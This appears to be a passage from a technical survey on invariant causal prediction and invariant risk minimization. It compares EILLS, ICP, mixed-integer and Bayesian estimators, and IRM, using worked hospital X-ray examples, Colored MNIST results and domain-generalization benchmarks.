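$$\frac1r\sum_e \mathbb{E}\left[(Y_e - w^\top X_e)^2\right] + \phi \sum_{j:\,w_j\neq 0}\ \frac1r\sum_e \left(\mathbb{E}\left[X_{e,j}(Y_e - w^\top X_e)\right]\right)^2$$

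Here $r$ is the number of environments, all with equal weight, and $\phi$ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if, in every environment, the residuals are uncorrelated with each predictor the model uses, however large the residuals are. This happens exactly when regressing on those predictors in each environment separately gives the coefficients $w$.

In the example with unequal scanners, a model that uses only cloudiness has no penalty. Adding the marks lowers the average error by up to 0.29 but incurs a penalty, because no single weight suits both hospitals. For $\phi$ below about 1.8, the reduction in error outweighs the penalty, and the marks get a weight between 0.25 and 0.29. Above that value, the solution jumps to $(1, 0)$, which excludes the marks.

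EILLS also recovers the ideal predictor in two cases where comparing single coefficients failed. In the oxygen example, where the dose is an effect of the grade, regressing on cloudiness alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both hospitals, and every set that contains the dose has coefficients that differ between the hospitals. A large enough $\phi$ therefore gives exactly $(1, 0)$, even though the outcome noise differs greatly between the hospitals.

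In the other case, the grade's effect on the dose is 0.5 in one hospital and 2 in the other, which makes the dose look stable in the regression on both predictors. But in a regression on the dose alone, its coefficient is 0.67 in one hospital and 0.44 in the other. EILLS again selects cloudiness if the penalty is strong enough. ICP selects nothing, because the grades have the same variance in both hospitals.

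The guarantee for EILLS requires that if a predictor correlates, on average over the environments, with the unexplained part of the outcome, every set of predictors containing it has different regression coefficients in at least two environments. Two environments can be enough to meet this condition. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* reports that when the condition holds, the estimates approach the true coefficients as fast as those of an ordinary regression do when no predictor is spurious.

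ICP and EILLS err in opposite directions when this condition fails. Suppose doctors at every hospital place chest tubes in response to the outcome in the same way, and only the variance of the stable predictor differs between hospitals. The stable predictor is then invariant both on its own and together with the tube. ICP selects only the predictors common to both sets, so it leaves the tube out. EILLS selects the invariant set with the lower error, which includes the tube.

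### Environments with missing outcomes

A hospital may have thousands of X-rays but grades for only some of them. *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data* (Jia and Bradic, 2026) extends EILLS to this situation. A prediction model, which may differ from hospital to hospital, fills in the missing grades. The analyst then uses the X-rays with real grades to correct the model's errors.

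If the model's predicted grades average 2.3 over all X-rays, but exceed the real grades by 0.3 on average where real grades exist, the corrected average is 2.0. The same correction works for the averages of products that EILLS uses. It requires the graded and ungraded X-rays within a hospital to come from the same distribution, which would not hold if, for example, radiologists graded only the difficult cases.

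Jia and Bradic derived finite-sample bounds on coefficient error and predictor selection. Both depend on the share of missing outcomes and the quality of the prediction model. In experiments, including one on bicycle rental data, the method had a lower prediction error even when the prediction model was biased, as long as the bias stayed within a reasonable range. The method needs the same kind of difference between environments as EILLS, because filling in outcomes cannot create variation that the environments lack.

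### The difficulty of the search

ICP and the exact version of EILLS go through all subsets of the predictors, about $10^{15}$ of them when there are 50 predictors. *Fundamental Computational Limits* proves that no fast algorithm works in every case unless P = NP, meaning that a computer could quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Even with two environments and exactly known covariances, it is NP-hard to decide whether any nonempty set of predictors has the same nonzero coefficients in both.

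The proof translates a standard logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a regression problem. The puzzle has $k$ clauses, each made of three statements about true-or-false variables, and a solution must make at least one statement in every clause true. A clause with three different variables has seven acceptable combinations of values. The regression problem has one predictor for each of each clause's acceptable combinations, plus one extra, for a total of $7k + 1$.

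In the first environment, the predictors are uncorrelated, and each has a coefficient of 1 in any set the analyst chooses. In the second, the covariances keep every coefficient at 1 only if the set contains the extra predictor and exactly one combination per clause, and no two combinations contradict each other. An invariant set therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for finding invariant sets would also solve 3SAT quickly, and nobody knows a fast method for 3SAT.

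The problem remains hard even if there is at most one invariant set, and even if an approximate answer is enough. It also remains hard when the predictors are uncorrelated in all environments but one. But if they are uncorrelated in every environment, a coefficient does not depend on which other predictors are in the model, so the analyst can compare coefficients one at a time. The conservative rule assumes this case, so it takes little computation.

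### Mixed-integer optimization

A worst-case result does not rule out good methods for ordinary data. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb measure how far a set $S$ is from invariance with a score that, for two environments, is

$$I(S) = \left\|w_A^S - w_B^S\right\|^2 + \rho\,(\nu_A^S - \nu_B^S)^2$$

where $w_e^S$ are the coefficients of environment $e$'s regression on $S$ and $\nu_e^S$ is its mean squared error. With more environments, the score is a weighted average over all pairs. Their estimator minimizes the pooled error plus a multiple of this score and a small charge for each predictor.

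They write the choice of predictors as a list of zeros and ones. Allowing values in between makes the problem convex and easy to solve, and the solution gives a lower bound on what any list of only zeros and ones can achieve. A solver can discard whole groups of sets whose bound is worse than the value of the best set found so far. It can also stop early and report how far its answer could be from the best one. Solving the problem exactly still takes much longer as the number of predictors grows. For larger problems, they therefore add or remove one predictor at a time until no single change helps. In their tests, this method was much faster and about as accurate.

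Comparing errors as well as coefficients can reveal a spurious predictor that EILLS might miss. In one example, regressing on the dose alone gives a coefficient of 0.5 in both hospitals, but a mean squared error of 1 in hospital A and 1.5 in hospital B. The condition for EILLS fails, but the new method's weaker condition holds because it requires only that the coefficients or the errors change. In simulations close to this example, with 500 samples per environment, EILLS frequently included the dose. However, the new method again requires the outcome noise to be equal across environments. In the oxygen example, the score would penalize the correct set unless $\rho$ were zero.

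If this condition and some standard ones hold, there are not too many environments, and the penalty per predictor is suitably small, then the squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients is at most a constant times $s\log p/n$, where $p$ is the number of predictors, $s$ is the largest number the method may select, and $n$ is the size of the smallest environment. If the true coefficients are also not too small, the method selects exactly the right predictors with probability at least $1 - 7/p$.

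The same score gives a more powerful alternative to ICP for analysts who want a guarantee against false selections. For each predictor, the method finds the most invariant set that leaves it out. If that set is clearly not invariant, the predictor must belong to every invariant set. This requires one test per predictor instead of one per subset, and a resampling procedure sets the thresholds. In large samples, the chance of selecting any non-cause stays below the chosen error rate. In simulations with ten predictors, these tests found more true causes than ICP did.

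Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb also used data from a light tunnel, a computer-controlled device with a light source, polarizing filters and sensors. The true causes are known from the physical setup. Five of the 11 predictors influence the infrared reading used as the outcome. With up to ten environments of 1,000 observations each, their estimator had the best balance between finding causes and avoiding false selections once there were enough environments. EILLS came close on that measure but selected substantially more non-causes. The estimator did well even though two of the five causes act nonlinearly, which its linear model does not quite capture.

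### A Bayesian version

Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, use the differences between environments more directly. In their model, each predictor has one of two roles. A stable predictor helps to explain the outcome, and its coefficient is the same in all environments. If the outcome helps to explain the predictor, with a separate coefficient in each environment, the predictor is spurious. The model compares the two explanations for each predictor and gives a probability for each role.

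With ten environments, a model has ten coefficients for a spurious predictor, one per environment, but only one for a stable predictor. Bayesian methods favor the simpler explanation unless the data clearly contradict it, though how strongly they favor it depends on settings the analyst chooses.

To identify each predictor's role, the environments must differ in several ways. Leaving out stable predictors must change the mean or variance of what remains unexplained. Adding spurious predictors must introduce a relation to the outcome whose strength, relative to the noise, differs between at least two environments. In the example with unequal scanners, this relative strength is 0.17 in hospital A and 0.06 in hospital B. A chest tube with the same relation to the outcome in every environment would not meet this requirement.

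Under further conditions, the probability of the correct set approaches 1 as the data grow, and the estimated coefficients approach the true ones. This holds even though the method fits a simplified model, in which the spurious predictors depend on the outcome but not directly on the stable predictors. Irrelevant predictors, which are unrelated to the outcome in every environment, fit equally well as stable or spurious, so a second step removes them. The model has a single noise variance for the outcome, which again excludes cases like the oxygen example.

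### Cheap shrinkage or costly exclusion

The table compares what the methods assume and what they do with a spurious predictor whose coefficients differ but have the same sign.

| Method | Equal outcome noise | Change in the stable predictors | Same-sign spurious predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative rule | Not assumed | Not assumed | Keeps the smaller coefficient |
| ICP | Assumed | Assumed | Excludes it |
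| EILLS | Not assumed | Not assumed | Excludes it |
| Mixed-integer estimator | Assumed | Not assumed | Excludes it |
| Bayesian regression | Assumed | Assumed | Excludes it |

Excluding a spurious predictor helps more when its relation to the outcome may reverse. In the earlier example, where the coefficient on the marks is −0.5 in the new hospital, the excess error was 0.5 for the ideal predictor and 0.98 for the conservative rule. A test that selects nothing also loses the information in cloudiness, which raises its excess error to 1.5 if cloudiness has a coefficient of 1 and a variance of 1. Testing therefore beats the rule on average only if it finds the correct set more than 52% of the time. If the coefficient on the marks is zero in the new hospital, the rule's excess error is 0.08, and the test must find the correct set more than 92% of the time.

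If the test selects no predictors, the analyst can still fall back on the conservative rule. A partial selection is more dangerous because the output doesn't show how much predictive information was lost. When there are many stable predictors, for example, ICP may select two and drop the rest.

The penalized regression from *Fundamental Computational Limits* allows choices between these extremes. In its simplest form, the penalty on each predictor comes from regressions on that predictor alone. In the example with unequal scanners, the weight on the marks falls steadily from 0.29 to zero as the penalty grows, rather than jumping as it does with EILLS. But if two stable predictors are correlated more strongly in one hospital than in the other, their coefficients in these single-predictor regressions also vary, so the method penalizes them too.

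The general form also uses regressions on up to $k$ predictors at once. Each predictor's penalty comes from the most stable of these regressions that includes it. With $k = 2$, two correlated stable predictors are not penalized, because the regression on both is the same in every environment. The amount of computation rises with $k$. For 100 predictors, $k = 1$ requires 100 regressions in each environment, $k = 2$ requires 5,050 and $k = 3$ requires 166,750. If every stable predictor belongs to some invariant set of at most $k$ predictors, and the condition for EILLS holds, a strong enough penalty recovers the true coefficients exactly.

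The method did comparatively well on stock returns, where relations change often. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* tests it on two real estate companies, American Tower and Simon Property Group. The predictors were the other companies' returns on the same day and all companies' returns on the day before. The researchers trained the models on two periods of 100 days, tuned them on the next 200 days and tested them on four later periods. In the worst of these periods, the method with $k = 2$ explained on average 13% of the variance for American Tower and 5% for Simon Property Group. In its worst period, Causal Dantzig predicted both companies' returns less accurately than a constant prediction did.

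## Learning an invariant representation

Methods that select predictors can only choose among the columns they are given. If image software outputs only the sum and the difference of cloudiness and scanner marks, both columns include the marks, but adding them gives twice the cloudiness, which is invariant. The same problem arises with the pixels of an X-ray, where there are many more columns. Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimization (IRM) to find invariant combinations like this one.

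### A problem with two levels

IRM looks for a transformation $\Phi$ of the predictors, called a representation, and a model $w$ that makes predictions from its output:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that } w \text{ minimizes } R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi) \text{ over all } \bar w \text{, for every } e$$

$R_e$ is the average error in environment $e$. The condition contains a separate minimization for each environment, so a direct search would have to solve all of them again each time $\Phi$ changes.

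Arjovsky and colleagues show why the shortcut of penalizing the distance between $w$ and each environment's own best model fails. Suppose the representation multiplies the scanner marks by a number $c$. Setting $c = 0$ removes the marks, but as $c$ approaches zero, each hospital's best weight on the shrunken marks grows in proportion to $1/c$, so the penalty grows without limit.

Their practical version fixes $w$ at the number 1, so that $\Phi$ is the whole model, and penalizes a derivative:

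$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \left[R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

The derivative is zero if multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 does not reduce the error in that environment. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a coefficient vector has zero penalty exactly when it can be written as a linear representation followed by a linear model that is optimal in every environment.

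### Why the penalty is not convex

For a linear model with coefficients $v$ and squared error, the derivative is $2v^\top\Sigma_e(v - w_e^*)$. The vectors that make it zero form an ellipsoid through the origin and the environment's own coefficients $w_e^*$. A model has zero penalty only if $v$ lies on every environment's ellipsoid.

Suppose cloudiness and scanner marks are uncorrelated with variance 1, and their coefficients are $(1, 0.5)$ in hospital A and $(1, 0.2)$ in hospital B. The ellipsoids are then circles that meet at $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$. The second point is the ideal predictor and has the lower error, so IRM selects it. The conservative rule would give $(1, 0.2)$.

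Halfway between these points, at $(0.5, 0)$, the derivative is −0.5 in both hospitals, so the penalty is positive. The penalty is therefore not convex, because a convex function cannot be zero at two points and positive between them. With $\lambda = 100$, there is a second local minimum near $(0.0025, 0)$, and gradient descent in small steps from zero ends there, with a model that predicts almost nothing. In one published setup for images, the penalty therefore starts only after 190 of 500 training steps.

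### The line through the coefficients

If the covariance matrices are equal, the exact linear solution is the point nearest the origin on the line through the two hospitals' coefficient vectors, with distance measured by $b^\top\Sigma b$. The maximin effect is the nearest point on the segment between the two vectors.

To see why, let $f$ be the nearest point on the line. A vector $v$ has zero penalty when $v^\top\Sigma v = v^\top\Sigma w_e^*$ in both hospitals. Its explained variance is then $v^\top\Sigma v$ in each, so IRM selects the longest such vector. The point $f$ has zero penalty, and every other vector $v$ with zero penalty satisfies $v^\top\Sigma v = v^\top\Sigma f$, which makes it shorter than $f$.

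In the example, the line contains $(1, 0)$ but the segment does not. IRM can therefore exclude a spurious predictor whose coefficients have the same sign in every environment, but maximin regression cannot.

Two hospitals are not enough to exclude two spurious predictors. If their coefficients are $(1, 0.5, -0.3)$ and $(1, -0.1, 0.6)$, the line through them does not contain $(1, 0, 0)$, and IRM gives $(1, 0.21, 0.14)$, which is also the maximin effect. Adding a third hospital with coefficients $(1, 0.3, 0.4)$ gives a plane that contains $(1, 0, 0)$, so IRM recovers the ideal predictor, while the maximin effect does not change. In general, excluding $q$ spurious predictors requires $q + 1$ hospitals.

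### The linear guarantee

Arjovsky and colleagues proved a result that also covers unequal covariance matrices and effects of the outcome. They assume

$$Y_e = \gamma^\top Z_e^1 + \varepsilon_e, \qquad X_e = S(Z_e^1, Z_e^2)$$

The stable quantities $Z^1$ are independent of the noise $\varepsilon$, which has mean zero. The spurious quantities $Z^2$ may be related to $Z^1$ and $\varepsilon$ in any way. The analyst sees only the $d$ columns of $X$, a linear mixture of $Z^1$ and $Z^2$ from which some linear transformation can recover $Z^1$.

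The environments must lie in "linear general position". For a representation of rank $r$, which keeps $r$ independent combinations of the columns, this means that their number exceeds $d - r + d/r$ and that, for every nonzero vector $x$, the vectors

$$\mathbb{E}[X_eX_e^\top]\,x - \mathbb{E}[X_e\varepsilon_e]$$

span more than $d - r$ dimensions. The second part rules out environments that are too alike, such as random halves of one data set. Under these conditions, if a representation of rank $r$ has the same best model in all the training environments, that model is also best in every other environment that follows the same equations.

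With ten columns and a representation of rank five, the theorem requires at least eight environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call it pessimistic. In their simulations, which had 20 predictors and only three environments, IRM estimated the coefficients more accurately than pooled regression and invariant causal prediction in all eight settings. They also used one of the three environments to choose $\lambda$.

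The table compares this guarantee with the one for the conservative ensemble.

| | Conservative ensemble | IRM, linear case |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | Two | More than $d - r + d/r$, in linear general position |
| Spurious quantities | Confounded with the outcome, not effects of it, and uncorrelated with the other predictors | Any relation to the outcome and the stable quantities |
| Columns | Each is either stable or spurious | Any linear mixture from which the stable quantities are recoverable |
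| Result | Closer to the ideal predictor than pooled regression, apart from ties, and equal to it if all spurious coefficients conflict in sign or are zero in one environment | A model that is invariant in the training environments is invariant in all environments |
| Computation | Provably reaches the result | No guarantee of finding such a model |

Ahuja and colleagues point out that, with two environments, the IRM algorithm is not guaranteed to improve on pooled regression. The exact solution does have this guarantee when there are only confounders and the covariance matrices are equal, because the pooled coefficients then also lie on the line and cannot have a smaller spurious part than the nearest point.

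The search is the weaker part of the method. In the oxygen example, where the dose is an effect of the grade, only $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ have zero penalty. Of these, $(1,0)$ has the lower prediction error, so the exact solution is the ideal predictor. In the published experiment with the same noise variances, however, the IRM algorithm ended at $(0.63, 0.44)$.

Arjovsky and colleagues tried to extend the theorem to nonlinear representations but could not find a suitable condition on the environments. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) is one of several later attempts at the nonlinear case.

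### Colored digits

The standard test of IRM is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from pictures of handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a random 25% of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that recognized every digit would match the labels 75% of the time. Each picture is red or green. The color agrees with the label in 80% of the pictures in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

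*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to two inputs, digit group and color, each coded as −1 or 1. Ordinary regressions on these inputs show why comparing the signs of their coefficients does not help.

| Regression | Coefficient on digit | Coefficient on color |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 0.35 | 0.49 |
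| Second training environment | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Pooled, equal shares | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Conservative rule | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Constrained game | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Test environment | 0.21 | −0.71 |

Color has a positive coefficient in both training environments, so the rule only reduces its weight. The sign conflict appears only in the test environment, which no method uses in training. Whenever color has more weight than the digit, the model classifies by color, so pooled regression, the rule and the game would all classify 10% of test pictures correctly.

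The sizes of the coefficients do contain the missing information. A regression on the digit alone gives a coefficient of 0.5 in both environments, while a regression on color alone gives 0.6 in one and 0.8 in the other. The exact IRM solution uses only the digit.

With real images and neural networks, Arjovsky and colleagues obtained these accuracies:

| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
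| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM came within about six percentage points of the accuracy of a network given no color information. However, as Kamath and colleagues note, the researchers chose the settings that gave IRM the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments, so they relied on test data that an analyst facing a new hospital would not have.

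### The ensemble game on the same test

In 2020, Ahuja and colleagues proposed an ensemble game whose equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors. They tested two versions on the colored digits and three similar data sets. One version uses the images as they are, and the other also learns a representation. The table gives test accuracy, with the standard deviation over ten runs.

| Data | Pooled | IRM | Game, fixed representation | Game, learned representation |
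|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 10.5% | 62.8 ± 9.6% | 59.9 ± 2.7% | 49.1 ± 3.4% |
| Colored clothing | 22.5% | 55.3 ± 12.4% | 69.3 ± 5.8% | 70.2 ± 1.5% |
| Colored shapes | 10.0% | 51.8 ± 6.0% | 48.6 ± 3.1% | 50.0 ± 0.2% |
| Clothing with noise patches | 20.1% | 63.9 ± 11.0% | 62.0 ± 2.0% | 61.5 ± 0.5% |

The game was about as accurate as IRM, or better, on most of the data, and its results varied less between runs. But on the colored shapes, neither method did noticeably better than guessing, which gives 50% because each task has two classes.

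The results also depend on when training stopped, because the game alternates between a more accurate state that relies on color and a less accurate one that hardly does. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training in the less accurate state, using the threshold they had picked from the accuracy plot.

This rule does not use the test data, but it always selects the state that relies less on color. An analyst has to know in advance that the less accurate state is better. If training had stopped at the other end of the swing, the game would have returned a model that relies on color. The scores are therefore evidence for the game combined with this stopping rule, not for the game's equilibrium.

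### Too few environments

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) found an exact threshold for classification. In their model, the label shifts the average of some invariant features by the same amount in every environment, and shifts the average of $q$ other features by an amount that depends on the environment. All the features have normally distributed noise, and the analyst sees a linear mixture of them.

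With more than $q$ environments, except in degenerate cases, every linear solution that satisfies IRM's condition and predicts anything ignores the varying features. With $q$ or fewer, if the shifts are linearly independent, some solution uses the varying features and has a lower error than the ideal predictor, so it scores better under IRM's objective.

The construction combines features that vary across environments into one that looks invariant. Suppose severe disease shifts two kinds of scanner marks by $(1, 0.2)$ in hospital A and $(0.2, 1)$ in hospital B, mild disease shifts them by the opposite amounts, and the noise has variance 1. The sum of the marks shifts by 1.2 in both hospitals, so the best classifier based on the sum is the same in both.

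A model can even satisfy IRM's condition with the varying features alone. If the only invariant feature shifts by 0.5, classifying by it gives an error rate of 31%, while classifying by the sum of the marks gives 20% in both training hospitals. In a third hospital, where the marks shift by $(-1, 0.2)$, the sum's error rate is 71%.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also object that the theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues assumes a representation of known rank, although the IRM objective does not determine the rank. For images, the number of environments the theorem requires grows with the number of pixels.

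### Nonlinear representations

With nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that appears invariant in training but fails elsewhere. They place a ball around the average of the varying features in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all the data. The model ignores the varying features inside these balls, but outside them it uses those features as pooled training would.

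With 100 varying features, the balls can be large enough that the model matches the ideal predictor on all but about four in a million training cases, which makes the penalty tiny. But if a new environment is far enough from all the training environments, almost none of its data fall inside the balls. If the relation between the label and the varying features is also strongly reversed there, the model is wrong more than 95% of the time.

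This example proves that a model can have a small penalty without being invariant in new environments, but not that gradient descent would find such a model. Kamath and colleagues reply that the example needs environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can memorize them. The construction does not apply to Colored MNIST, because both training environments contain red and green pictures of every digit.

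### A penalty that misses true invariance

Kamath and colleagues found a different failure, which does not depend on memorization. In their example, the digit group agrees with the label in 90% of cases. Color agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 75% in the other, so the digit is now the stronger signal. The table gives the coefficients on the two inputs and the squared error when color agrees in only 10% of cases.

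| Model | Digit | Color | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Conservative rule | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Pooled regression | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| IRM with a very strong penalty | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

(For pooled regression, the loss that Kamath and colleagues print corresponds to a slightly lower squared error, 0.56.)

The practical penalty makes the model rely more on color than pooled regression does. True invariance requires that, among all cases with a given prediction, the average outcome is the same in every environment. The penalty measures only whether rescaling all the predictions would lower the error. The model in the last row passes this weaker test in every environment, however strong the color relation is, even though it uses color. It also has a lower training error than the model that uses only the digit, so IRM selects it.

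Adding environments does not remove the false solutions as long as color disagrees with the label in less than 28% of cases in each environment. These solutions exist whenever the digit agrees with the label in more than about 85% of cases. The original test avoids them because the digit agrees with the label in only 75% of cases.

In experiments with neural networks on this version of the colored digits, IRM and pooled training had about the same test error. IRM's failure was clearer with a network that processed the digit and the color separately.

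Even exact invariance may not identify the best model. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem with two inputs, each of which gives an invariant predictor on its own. The first always has a loss of 0.47, while the loss of the second varies between environments. If the second has the lower loss in all the training environments, IRM selects it, even though it does worse than the first in other environments.

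### Sensitivity to sampling noise

In finite data, exactly invariant predictors rarely exist. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which IRM finds the right predictor and changed the probabilities by at most 0.005. IRM with an exact constraint then returned zero for every input. A moderate penalty is less fragile, but there is no established way to choose its strength.

IRM extrapolates beyond the observed coefficients, which lets it remove spurious predictors but also magnifies errors in the estimates. Suppose the true coefficients on cloudiness and scanner marks are $(2, 0.5)$ in one environment and $(2, 0.2)$ in the other. IRM then gives $(2, 0)$. If the coefficients on cloudiness are instead estimated as 2.03 and 1.98, the point nearest the origin on the line through the two coefficient vectors moves to $(1.89, -0.32)$, so the scanner marks get a substantial negative weight.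 The conservative rule gives $(1.98, 0.2)$ for the same estimates.

### Benchmarks and tuned pooled training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) uses equal conditions to compare methods for new environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped to develop IRM, built software called DomainBed with seven data sets, nine algorithms and three ways of choosing settings. When carefully implemented, pooled training performed as well as the best methods on all the data sets. They argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.

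*ERM++* (2023) further improved the pooled-training baseline, for example by tuning the length of training and averaging the network's weights. It outperformed all the recent methods it was compared with on DomainBed.

Recent comparisons still favor pooled training over IRM. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports the following test accuracies for ResNet-50, with settings chosen on the training environments:

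| Data | Pooled training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 83.8% | 81.1% |
| Office-Home | 66.6% | 58.2% |
| TerraIncognita | 47.2% | 38.7% |
| DomainNet | 41.6% | 30.6% |

Small differences between published scores mean little, because a method's score can change when it is rerun. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran pooled training on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different camera locations, and got 49.0%, compared with 46.1% in an earlier benchmark. It also reran IB-ERM, a method that also compresses the representation, and got 50.3%, compared with 56.4% originally. But IRM's deficits on the last three data sets in the table are larger than these discrepancies.

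Better features have raised accuracy much more than invariance penalties have. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a pooled linear model on features from CLIP, a network pre-trained on images and their captions, scored between 95.0% and 98.6% on PACS, depending on the network's size. CLIP's pre-training data probably included many paintings and cartoons, so the test styles may not have been new to it.

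A defense of IRM is that these benchmarks rarely contain the problem it addresses. Arjovsky and colleagues expected pooled training to do well when people label pictures by looking at them, because the relation between picture and label is then nearly the same across environments. They expected invariance to help more when the label comes from something other than the picture, as when a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise leaves open, for each application, whether the chosen environments can identify the invariant predictor.

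Evidence from medical images is not encouraging so far. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) examined classifiers for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. It used a separate network to learn how images vary between hospitals and apply those changes to the training images. The IRM classifier's outputs changed with the images, as did the pooled classifier's, so the IRM penalty had not produced the intended invariance even on the training data.
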